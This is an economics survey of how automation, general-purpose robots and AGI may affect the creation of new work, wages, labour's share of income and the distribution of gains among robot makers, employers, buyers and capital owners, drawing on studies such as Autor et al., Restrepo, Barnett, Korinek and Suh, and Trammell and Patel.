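Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new tasks directly by comparing editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles from 1930 to 2018. The bureau uses the index, which lists tens of thousands of titles, to classify the jobs people write on their forms. It adds a title when enough people report a job that fits no existing one. The researchers could therefore date the arrival of airplane designers (1950), mental-health counsellors (1970) and wind turbine technicians (2010), among others. They estimate that about 60 per cent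 of Americans working in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work.

That 60 per cent is probably too high. The public data did not show how many people held each title, so the estimate assumes that if a tenth of an occupation's titles are new, a tenth of its workers hold them. For the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues got access to what people had written on their forms. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, which is still a large share but well below the third or so that the older method would have given. Their matching rules tend to count doubtful cases as old work, so the true figure may be a little higher. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. Restaurants employed sommeliers long before the index added the title in 2010.

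*New Frontiers* also tests what creates new work. It compares the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of the tasks workers perform in each occupation and of what the occupation produces. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the tasks, as one for automatic mail processing resembles the work of mail handlers. It counts as augmentation, meaning that it may make the worker's output better or more varied, if it resembles what the occupation produces. For example, a patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the service a nail technician sells. A patent can count as both, and occupations with many automation patents tend to have many augmentation patents too.

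An occupation with 10 per cent more augmentation patents gained new job titles about 1.8 per cent faster over a decade. Automation patents did not predict new titles after accounting for augmentation. To estimate the causal effect on employment, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, which later hiring could not have influenced. They estimated that 10 per cent more augmentation raised an occupation's employment by 0.36 per cent over a decade, while 10 per cent more automation lowered it by 0.42 per cent.

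This partly answers the objection. Many new tasks do appear, and they appear where the theory predicts. But automation alone doesn't create them. A robot that takes over warehouse picking does not necessarily create new work for pickers, which depends on separate inventions that make people's output more valuable, or on growing demand. The balance has also become less favourable. Between 1940–1980 and 1980–2018, the estimated boost from augmentation fell by nearly half, while the estimated loss from automation nearly doubled. The estimates for the earlier period are imprecise, and the authors treat the shift as suggestive, but it agrees with the slowdown that Acemoglu and Restrepo found by a different method.

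Changes in demand can affect how much new work appears, even without new technology. An ageing population helped to create new kinds of care work, and competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles in the occupations it hit. Governments can also add to demand. During the Second World War the US government paid for large factories in some counties. In 1940 those counties had a similar share of new work to the counties without such a factory. By 1950 their share was 0.35 percentage points higher, and the gap was about twice as large in manufacturing. The effect is small next to the 7.2 per cent of American workers who were in new work that year, but it suggests that public spending can create new tasks. Many of the people who took up these tasks already lived in the counties with a factory.

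New work also pays slightly better, at least for a while. In recent data, people whose job titles date from 2000–2018 earn about 5 per cent more than similar people in older kinds of work in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is under 2 per cent for titles from 1980–2000 and has disappeared for titles from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think new work pays well while few people know how to do it, and the advantage fades as others learn. More capable people may also choose newer jobs, which would explain part of the premium. If scarce expertise is the main reason for the premium, workers need a steady supply of new tasks, because each batch raises pay only temporarily.

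### Whether people keep the advantage

All this evidence comes from a period when each machine could do only a narrow range of tasks. Susskind (2025), an economist known for arguing that technology may eventually leave people with too little work, accepts that the forces helping workers have tended to outweigh those harming them so far. But Susskind argues that technological progress can create plenty of new work without people being the best at doing it. In remarks reported by HRM Online, Susskind gives the example of satellite navigation, which makes some people better drivers today but will make driverless cars better in future.

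In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind therefore prefers to assume "task encroachment", in which machines take on more and more tasks with no fixed limit. This is an assumption too, and it doesn't include a timeline. But it shows how much the more hopeful result depends on the creation of new tasks that people, rather than machines, perform.

One reason people have usually done new tasks first is that too few customers want them at the start to justify a specialised machine. In those early years, workers learn to do the tasks well and earn a wage premium. A general-purpose robot that needed only a few demonstrations could start soon after a task appeared, before many people had learned it.

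Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, new tasks almost cancelled out a displacement of 0.48 per cent a year. By a rough calculation, if machines had taken half of those new tasks from the start, the rest would have restored only about 0.24 per cent a year, leaving a net loss of about the same size. That is about two-thirds of American workers' net loss after 1987, which was 0.35 per cent a year.

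Robots would affect some kinds of new work more than others. A drama therapist's clients probably want a person, and much of a cybersecurity analyst's work is on a screen, where software is more likely than a robot to take over. The new jobs most exposed to a capable general-purpose robot would be the physical ones in health and personal services. Task-specific machines mostly haven't automated that work, and many Americans without degrees have found new kinds of jobs in it since 1980.

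## Economic models in which machines can do almost all work

In the task model, people who lose one task can move to another, but a sufficiently capable general-purpose robot might leave them few tasks to move to. Several economists have modelled the extreme case of technology that can do all the work people do, which they usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody can test these models against data yet, but they show which assumptions lead to higher wages and which to lower ones.

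### The wage ceiling

If a robot can do everything a worker does, no employer will pay the worker more than the robot's hourly cost. Narrow machines already limit wages this way, but only for the tasks they do. If a warehouse can get bin-carrying robots for $17 per human-equivalent hour, it won't pay anyone more than $17 an hour to carry bins, but a worker who can earn $22 an hour driving a delivery van will leave. A robot that could also drive the van, unload it and mend the shelves would limit that worker's pay in every job they could take.

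The ceiling on wages doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, because cheap robots also make goods cheaper. If wages fell from $20 an hour to $3 and prices fell by 90 per cent, an hour's pay would buy 50 per cent more than before.

The robot's cost can also rise if electricity becomes more expensive. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Trammell makes this point in response to the common worry that no one would pay a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can power that much valuable work, many businesses will want it, and power-plant owners can charge far more for it. The ceiling on wages then rises with the price of electricity.

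### Why wages could rise or fall

Trammell defines full automation as a state in which machines can produce everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for the same work. Almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the labour share. The wage depends on both, as in the task model. If the labour share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, the wage would halve if output grew fivefold and double if output grew twentyfold.

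Much depends on how closely machines replace people. Let K be the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour, and set L at 1. In one of Trammell's examples, machines can produce everything alone, but people still add something different:

Y = (√K + √L)²

With one unit of machinery, output is 4, the wage is 2 and the labour share is 50 per cent. With 10,000 units, output is 10,201 and the labour share falls to about 1 per cent, but the wage rises to 101, about 50 times as high as before.

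If machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that output equals machines plus labor (Y = K + L), the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are. Trammell compares adding such robots to increasing the human population. If twice as many people have twice as much equipment, each person produces as much as before.

Adding machines lowers wages if land or some other fixed resource makes output grow more slowly than the inputs. For example, if output is Y = √(K + L), where K is machines and L is labor, the wage for one unit of labor is 0.5 with no machines and 0.05 with 99 units of them, because each person or robot has less of the fixed resource to work with.

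Wages can also fall without crowding if investors move their money away from the tools people use. In Trammell's example, goods can be made by machines alone or by machines and workers together. As machine-only production becomes more productive, investors put their money there, and workers end up with little equipment. If equipment earns 40 per cent of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, an eightfold improvement in machine-only production cuts the wage to a quarter. This assumes that the tools people use don't improve. If they improve as fast as the machines that work alone, wages rise.

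### When technology has to raise wages

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) ask when new technology must benefit workers. They assume constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), competition between firms, and a constant interest rate. Better technology then raises the average wage as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. At least one type of worker must gain, and all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) state the claim about all workers more cautiously, calling it "unlikely" that everyone's wages would fall.

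Herbert Simon had worked out the core of this result in 1965, as Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains. Suppose that one unit of goods takes a hours of work and b units of capital, and that a unit of capital costs 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. Competition keeps the price of the goods, set at 1, equal to their cost:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

If the interest rate is 5 per cent and it takes one hour of work and 0.4 units of capital to make one unit of output, the wage is 0.58. A new machine halves the work to 0.5 hours and raises the capital to 0.6 units. At the old wage, the new method costs 0.92 instead of 1, so firms adopt it and compete for workers until the wage reaches 0.74. As in the task model with a growing capital stock, the saving goes to labour because it is the only input that investors can't increase. The wage would fall only if the new demand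 for capital pushed the interest rate above about 18 per cent.

Now suppose robots do nearly everything, and a unit of goods takes only 0.01 hours of human work and 0.9 units of capital. At 5 per cent interest the wage is 5.5, more than nine times the original. At 11 per cent interest it is 0.1. When production needs so little human work, small changes in the cost of capital can raise or lower wages dramatically.

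Caselli and Manning don't see a clear reason for technology to raise interest rates. In a comment on Digitopoly's article, the economist Ben Moll replies that he and two colleagues overturn the result by assuming that investors need a higher return before they supply more capital. That assumption seems plausible if firms try to buy robots for most of the world's jobs within a decade or two.

A robot that needs no human help breaks a more basic condition. The hours of work, a, become zero, so the wage drops out of Simon's equation and competition for workers no longer holds it up. Caselli and Manning write that if robots were identical to people, labour would no longer be a fixed factor, and in the long run wages would fall to zero along with the prices of all goods. They call this total abundance and note that an economy couldn't reach it instantly. Their method compares economies that have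 finished adjusting, so it can't describe the transition.

Constant returns would also fail if robots depended on something scarce, such as a rare earth in Caselli and Manning's example.

### Pay tied to the cost of replacing a person

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computers can eventually do every kind of work using a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. The model includes physical work by treating computing power and energy as a single bundle, and it doesn't separately include the motors and metal that robots also need.

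Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Growing food, producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but it can't pay more than it would cost to automate.

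In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, long-run output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything workers do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. The cost of replicating workers' labour with computers is the most they can earn, and they earn exactly that. The labour share is H / (Q + H). It is 50 per cent if computers can do as much work as people and 1 per cent if they can do 99 times as much, and it tends to zero as computing power grows.

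Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages end up no lower than before AGI. A small, representative group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce goods the old way, and earn the old average wage. If average pay outside were lower, moving people into the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses people where they produce most, so average pay outside must be at least as high as the old wage.

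The argument covers only the average, so some groups can still lose. It also assumes that the zone needs nothing scarce apart from people. If its workers need farmland, they have to outbid the owners of machines for it. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, though a worker who owns no land might not benefit.

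The transition to this outcome can be smooth or abrupt. If the technology to automate the work exists but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the know-how to automate is scarce, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and workers whose skills were scarce lose their extra pay as soon as software can do the last of their tasks.

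Robots could bring either gradual or sudden change. Factories have to build them one at a time, which makes gradual change more likely. But once millions of versatile robots are at work, a software update could give all of them the skills for a new trade overnight.

### Scarce land and the subsistence wage

For Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the scarce inputs that Restrepo sets aside are the main problem. Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, uses a standard formula for output with labour L, capital K and land W:

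Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Robots and AI count as labour because they can do the same work as people. If labour and capital both grow by a factor g while land and the level of technology, A, stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of g⁻ᶜ, where c is the share of income that goes to landowners. If that share is 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage, and a millionfold increase cuts it to a quarter.

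Scarcity therefore acts slowly in this formula, and doubling productivity would cancel the effect of the thousandfold increase. Trammell also considers scarcity's effect weak near today's conditions, because only a small share of output currently goes to natural resources. Barnett expects technology to outpace scarcity for many years, perhaps long after AGI is in wide use, but he expects scarcity to have the larger effect once progress slows. Productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

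Before the Industrial Revolution, there was a floor under wages. When pay fell below what people needed to live, some starved, and the smaller workforce earned more. Robots would remove this floor if they cost less to run than a person needs to live. Their minimum cost is mostly energy, and it could be far lower than a person's.

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work they are least bad at relative to machines. Barnett accepts that this would give them something to do but points out that it doesn't guarantee enough pay to buy food.

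Wages could also crash much sooner if AGI multiplies faster than other kinds of capital. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. A fast-growing number of digital workers would then share a nearly fixed stock of roads, factories and tools. This danger seems smaller for robots, because making them requires factories and materials, and because they could help to build the railways.

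Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. The model doesn't produce these odds. In the discussion under Trammell's article, Barnett said the two had found almost the same conditions for falling wages. Trammell worries more than Barnett about investors abandoning the tools that people use.

People with very low wages need not be poor if they have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect such income to make most people much better off. They write for Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automation.

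### The race between automation and investment

Long-run results give little information about the decades in between. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition by splitting work into very small tasks and ranking them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Each year, machines can handle more complex tasks. If human tasks have no upper limit on complexity, some work always remains for people, and if enough remains, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing capacity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

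New jobs don't change this result, because Korinek and Suh treat a new job as a new combination of existing small tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, reading the result and trying again. A machine that can do every small task could therefore do a new job from the first day.

A small version of their model shows how wages can rise before they collapse. In it, machines can do nine times as much work as people, but only in some tasks. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and the number of machines is fixed.

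| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

When machines can do 50 per cent of tasks, most machines are concentrated in that half, and there are too few people to do the rest. Automating more tasks relieves this shortage and raises both output and wages. By 90 per cent, some tasks still need people, but there are enough workers to do them, and a worker earns only as much as machinery that does the same amount of work.

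Investment can reverse the fall in wages if people keep some tasks. If they keep 10 per cent of tasks and the stock of machines grows until it can do 99 times as much work as people, the wage rises from 1 to about 30. If machines can do every task, the wage stays at 1 however many machines investors add. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If automation continues at its traditional pace and there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, wages keep rising about as they have over the past century. If machines master all tasks within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves many difficult tasks still to be automated, and wages collapse but later recover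 as investment catches up. Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed supply of minerals worsens the outlook for wages, while automating research improves it.

Trammell objects to the way Korinek and Suh calculate the low level at which wages would settle. They fit a formula to today's economy and then make machines perfect substitutes for workers while holding one of the formula's parameters fixed. Holding a different parameter fixed could give almost any answer, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. The table above has the same weakness, because the wage of 1 comes from the assumption that a worker and a unit of machinery do equal amounts of work.

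In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Berg, Buffie and Zanna ask how long wages might take to recover. They separate robots, which compete closely with workers, from traditional capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment. Robots make traditional capital more useful, as extra workers would, so firms invest in more of it. The added capital makes workers more productive, but it also makes more robots worth buying, which holds wages back. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, so only capital owners and, in some versions, skilled workers invest.

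In the main version of the model, where robots compete with people in all tasks, real wages fall at first. They eventually rise permanently, but that "can easily take generations", which would be too late for today's older workers.

Berg and colleagues also tried versions in which robots do only some tasks, replace only unskilled workers, or work in only one part of the economy. In all of them, automation increased both growth and inequality, and the version with unskilled workers has a section called "Distributional Carnage". Income per head rose by 30 to 240 per cent in the long run across these versions. When robots and people were very close substitutes, small improvements in robots produced large gains.

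These results depend partly on who saves. Berg and colleagues describe earlier models by Jeffrey Sachs and co-authors in which wage earners do all the saving. In these models, when robots cut wages, saving and investment also fall, and each generation can be poorer than the one before. Berg and colleagues find the saving assumption unrealistic because most American wage earners save little.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which early automation relies partly on workers' savings, so rapid displacement of workers could reduce the savings that fund it. Past a point called breakaway, income from machines can pay for all further automation. More machine labour lowers workers' total income if machines are close substitutes for people and raises it otherwise. Near full automation, that total can shrink because few jobs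 are left, even while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay among people who still have jobs would then be a misleading measure of how workers as a whole are doing.

### Why the body matters separately from the mind

Most of these models assume that a machine that can think like a person can also do physical work like a person. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, instead divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers any work a person could do remotely, and a physical sector. The physical sector includes highly skilled jobs that require presence, such as surgery and classroom teaching. Up to 60 per cent of American workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the intelligence sector is large.

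Production requires both intelligence work and physical work. Better recipes, for example, help a restaurant only so much if it has one cook and one stove. AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so firms automate intelligence work first, and the displaced workers move into physical jobs. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall because too many people compete for physical work.

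A rough calculation shows how strong the crowding could be. Suppose that 60 of every 100 workers do intelligence work and all of them move to physical jobs. The physical workforce grows from 40 to 100, so two and a half times as many workers share each van, workshop and hospital bed. If equipment earns 40 per cent of the sector's income, an extra worker adds about 31 per cent less output than before. Higher demand for physical work could offset this fall, but many newcomers would lack the skills of an electrician or a nurse.

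In the simulations, the speed of AI progress can change what happens to wages. When AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence work and then level off. They rise and then fall if AI capital doubles only every two years and online products can easily replace physical ones, as a video lesson might replace an in-person class.

Kording and Marinescu recommend investment in physical capital because it would make people in physical jobs more productive. A general-purpose robot is also physical capital, but it could take over those people's work, whether they are experienced electricians or programmers who retrained as electricians. This is the main reason to study robots separately from AI software, which can displace most office workers and still leave them physical jobs to move into.

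Robots would also ease the shortage of physical work that limits AI's contribution, so output could grow much faster. Korinek and Suh's race implies that people would gain from that growth only while they still did something that robots couldn't.

### Weak links

Some economists think that such tasks will limit both growth and displacement for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as weak links, each of them essential to the finished product. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses and no one to operate treats few patients. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive in tasks that account for a share s of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, output is multiplied by

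(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of American output. With their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3, having infinitely productive machines do all of this work would raise output by only 18 per cent. The gain rises to 50 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and output more than triples at 0.75.

The same logic applies to robots. If machines could do 95 per cent of everything with infinite productivity, output would be about 3.6 times today's, according to the formula with an elasticity of 0.3. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as people got better at the last 5 per cent. Nearly all income would go to those people, because machine work would be almost free and human work would be scarce. If machines could do the last 5 per cent too, growth would explode and nearly all income would go to capital.

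Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. These three tasks all require a body, so whether weak links protect workers depends a good deal on how capable general-purpose robots become.

Using American data since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if their existing machines had kept improving. Their model projects that growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if the future resembles that period. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, growth in the model explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

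The historical estimates depend heavily on how fast automation is assumed to have happened. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

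*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the model also understates the effect of deliberate effort. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because removing those would be most profitable. High pay for the last human electricians, for example, would be a strong reason to build a robot electrician. Coey adds that AI may act as a stock of digital workers, which can grow much faster than the human workforce, but admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

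Bottlenecks can delay the extreme outcomes. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, argues that bottlenecks and falling prices could make automation good for workers under some conditions. As with new tasks, though, the remaining work may not go to the people who lost their old jobs, and it may not pay well if many others can do it, as with running a kindergarten class.

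### The models compared

The models' wage predictions differ mainly because of their assumptions about whether any tasks remain for people, whether something other than labour is scarce, and how quickly investment responds.

| Model | Main assumptions | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Labour is the only fixed input; competition; constant interest rate; investment goods don't become relatively dearer | Average wage rises; the result fails if robots are identical to people |
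| Trammell | Machines can produce everything; several versions of scarcity and substitution | Rise if people still add something different; stagnate with perfect substitutes; fall with crowding or if investors abandon workers' tools |
| Restrepo | Computers can do all work; computing power grows without limit; no other scarce input | Average ends no lower than before, but pay can't exceed the cost of replicating a worker; labour share tends to zero |
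| Barnett | AGI replaces all labour; land and energy are scarce; technological progress eventually slows | May rise for years, then probably fall below subsistence |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines master ever more complex tasks while investment tries to keep up | Can rise forever if enough complex tasks remain; collapse if machines master them all |
| Berg and colleagues | Robots are close substitutes for people; workers don't save | Fall first, then rise, possibly after generations |
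| Edhan and Hellman | Machine labour earns income that pays for more automation | Total labour income can shrink while pay in the remaining jobs holds or rises |
| Kording and Marinescu | AI automates thinking; people move to physical work | Rise, then fall in the baseline; rise and level off if AI grows very fast |
| Jones and Tonetti | Every task is essential, and machines improve faster than people | Labour receives nearly all income if some tasks always need people, and almost none if machines do everything |

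## Who receives the income when robots replace labour

Models of near-total automation divide income between labour and capital, but capital has many owners, from the founders of a robot company to a pensioner with a few shares. Tracing who receives the income from a single hour of work helps to distinguish these owners.

If a worker costs an employer $20 an hour and a robot that does the same work costs $5 an hour to provide, replacing the worker saves $15 an hour. The $5 covers the machine, its energy and maintenance, and an ordinary return for whoever financed it.

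Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and a robot that can do the same job costs $5 an hour to supply. If only one company makes a suitable robot, it can charge almost $20 an hour and keep nearly all of the $15 saving. If several companies make one, they undercut each other until the price is close to $5, and the employer keeps the saving. If the employer also has competitors, they all cut their prices, and the saving goes to the people who buy the product.

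A worker replaced by a robot loses the difference between the old wage and the wage in the next-best job. If the old job paid $20 an hour and the next-best pays $14, the worker loses $6 an hour. If the robot costs $5 an hour, the economy as a whole gains $9, which is the $14 of work the worker now does elsewhere minus the cost of the robot. If the worker could add less than $5 an hour elsewhere, the replacement would make the economy poorer, because the robot would cost more than the worker's new work was worth.

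A sole robot maker may not be able to charge $20 for long. Displaced workers would come back for slightly more than $14, so the employer has no reason to pay more than that for a robot. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, work out this limit on the price for a foreign company that sells AI to firms in a small country. They find that a monopolist typically charges the full limit, so its price depends on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere.

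| Who competes | Robot maker | Employer | Buyers | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maker; the wage for the job stays at $20 | +$15 | 0 | 0 | −$6 |
| One maker; displaced workers would return for $14 | +$9 | +$6 | 0 | −$6 |
| Many makers; the employer has no competitors | 0 | +$15 | 0 | −$6 |
| Many makers and many employers | 0 | 0 | +$15 | −$6 |

In the last case, the worker gets something back as a buyer, but probably not enough to cover the loss. A loss of $6 an hour is $240 over a 40-hour week. To recover that through lower prices, the worker would have to make weekly purchases of products from which robots had removed a total of 16 hours of labour.

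A task-specific machine does not affect the $14 job. A versatile robot might do that job too, and if the job's wage fell to $8, the worker's loss would double from $6 to $12. If only one company made the robot, it would then have to charge less than $8, so its margin would shrink from $9 to $3.

### Market power among robot makers

General-purpose robots may give their makers more market power than welding arms do. Robots that share a model can all improve from what one of them learns, while a welding arm with a fixed program learns nothing from other arms. The company with the most robots at work therefore collects the most experience, which could help it sell still more robots. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, discuss a similar risk for the large AI models behind chatbots, where the market might "tip" towards a single supplier. The robot market would probably tip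 more slowly, since the leading company also has to build factories and repair machines.

Rivals can limit this advantage if they learn to copy the leader quickly or if extra experience adds less and less. Athey and Scott Morton think that open models and fast followers might restrain the leading AI companies, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that it is hard to stop others from catching up. Chinese suppliers could do the same in robotics, unless governments keep them out on security grounds. Even with many manufacturers of robot bodies, prices could stay high if every body needed the same company's model or chips, and that company could collect most of the $15.

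Agility's heavy losses don't suggest that it can charge what it likes, but a young company's losses are poor evidence about a mature market.

In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a supplier with market power charges a fee for each unit of use and a fixed fee for access. The usage fee raises the cost of each product, and the access fee keeps some firms out of the market, which leaves buyers with less choice. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. A robot maker could do the same with an hourly rental fee and a deployment fee.

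High robot prices may not help displaced workers either. In older models, employers hire some people back when machines become more expensive. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms have reorganised around the machine and don't reverse this after a moderate price rise. In the example, a robot whose price rises from $5 to $10 is still cheaper than a person at $14. The displaced worker doesn't get the job back and now pays more for the product, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

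The OECD paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that firms adopting non-generative AI haven't gained significant market power. It also finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is concentrated, though this is only a correlation. These results are mildly encouraging for buyers hoping that employers will pass on their savings, but they concern software much more than robots.

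### Buyers, and people who need help at home

When robots make work cheaper, buyers save on the help they already pay for and can also gain by buying more. Suppose an older person pays for ten hours of help a week at $20 an hour. If robots can do it for $5, the same $200 buys 40 hours. A neighbour who would pay at most $12 an hour buys no help at $20, but would buy robot help at $5 and gain $7 of value on each hour. The neighbour's robot help displaces no paid worker, although it may free a daughter or husband who was doing the work unpaid.

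General-purpose robots could bring large gains of this kind, but only if their makers compete. If a monopolist charges just under $14, the neighbour still buys nothing. Someone who wants company as much as clean laundry also may not consider an hour of a robot's work equal to an hour of a person's.

### Owners of capital

Competition can reduce the robot maker's profit to zero, but the investors who finance the robot still need a return. If that return rises from $1 to $2 an hour, the robot's hourly cost rises from $5 to $6, and investors receive a dollar that would otherwise have gone to buyers.

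*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) builds a model around this effect. Caselli and Manning's hopeful result assumed a constant interest rate. *Uneven Growth* instead assumes that people sometimes lose or spend their whole fortune and start again from their wages. Investors therefore don't accumulate wealth without limit, and a permanent increase in the demand for capital permanently raises its return.

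In the simplest version,

return − rate of impatience = p × σ × α

Here p is how often fortunes disappear, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises α, and a rise from 20 to 25 per cent widens the gap between the return and the rate of impatience by a quarter. Existing fortunes then grow faster, so wealth becomes more concentrated. Wages can stagnate because capital owners receive part of the productivity gain.

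Moll and colleagues then simulate the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Real wages fall at the bottom and middle, and the gap between top incomes and the rest widens. Their measure of inequality among top incomes rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the increase seen in the actual data. This means that the richest 1 per cent's share of the income of the richest 10 per cent rises from about 35 to about 45 per cent.

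This probably overstates automation's part, because the simulation attributes the whole fall in the labour share to it. The theory also has to explain why interest rates on government bonds fell during these decades. Moll and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is the return on investors' total wealth, which they estimate rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

The effect on households depends on who owns the capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) collects American figures on inequality. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022.

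Owning a home may not give people much of a share in the income from robots. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and robots don't make an ordinary house more productive. Many of the companies that might gain most aren't open to small investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, and Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue because outsiders find it hard to value a firm whose main asset is secret technology.

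### How large capital's share could become

Trammell and Patel use these figures to revisit the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Hammers needed workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each extra hammer was worth less and wages rose, which partly offset the growth in inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates that strongly supports the view that American capital has not been an easy substitute for labour.

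Extra capital becomes less useful when there are too few workers to use it. Trammell and Patel expect robots and AI to remove this limit, because robots can do the work instead. Capital's share of income would then approach 100 per cent. They suggest that if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving more and earning higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

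The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. If capital receives 40 per cent of income today, for example, how far that share rises depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

| Capital per worker | Capital's share if the elasticity is 0.8 | Capital's share if the elasticity is 2 |
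|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times today's | 27% | 68% |
| 1,000 times today's | 11% | 95% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 2, capital's share rises, but it approaches 100 per cent only after an enormous amount of capital has accumulated. Wages rise as capital accumulates, because the people still working have much more capital to work with. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier and that capital's share will reach 60 or 70 per cent. For the share to reach 100 per cent, the return on one more machine must stay above what investors require, however many machines there already are.

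Albrecht doubts that it will, partly because fast progress makes machines obsolete. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, it has to earn 33 per cent of its value a year. For a $25,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year, this is $8,250 a year, or $1.65 an hour, before energy and maintenance. A robot that replaces a worker paid $20 an hour can easily earn that. Once robots do all the well-paid tasks, it becomes harder to find work worth $1.65 an hour for another robot.

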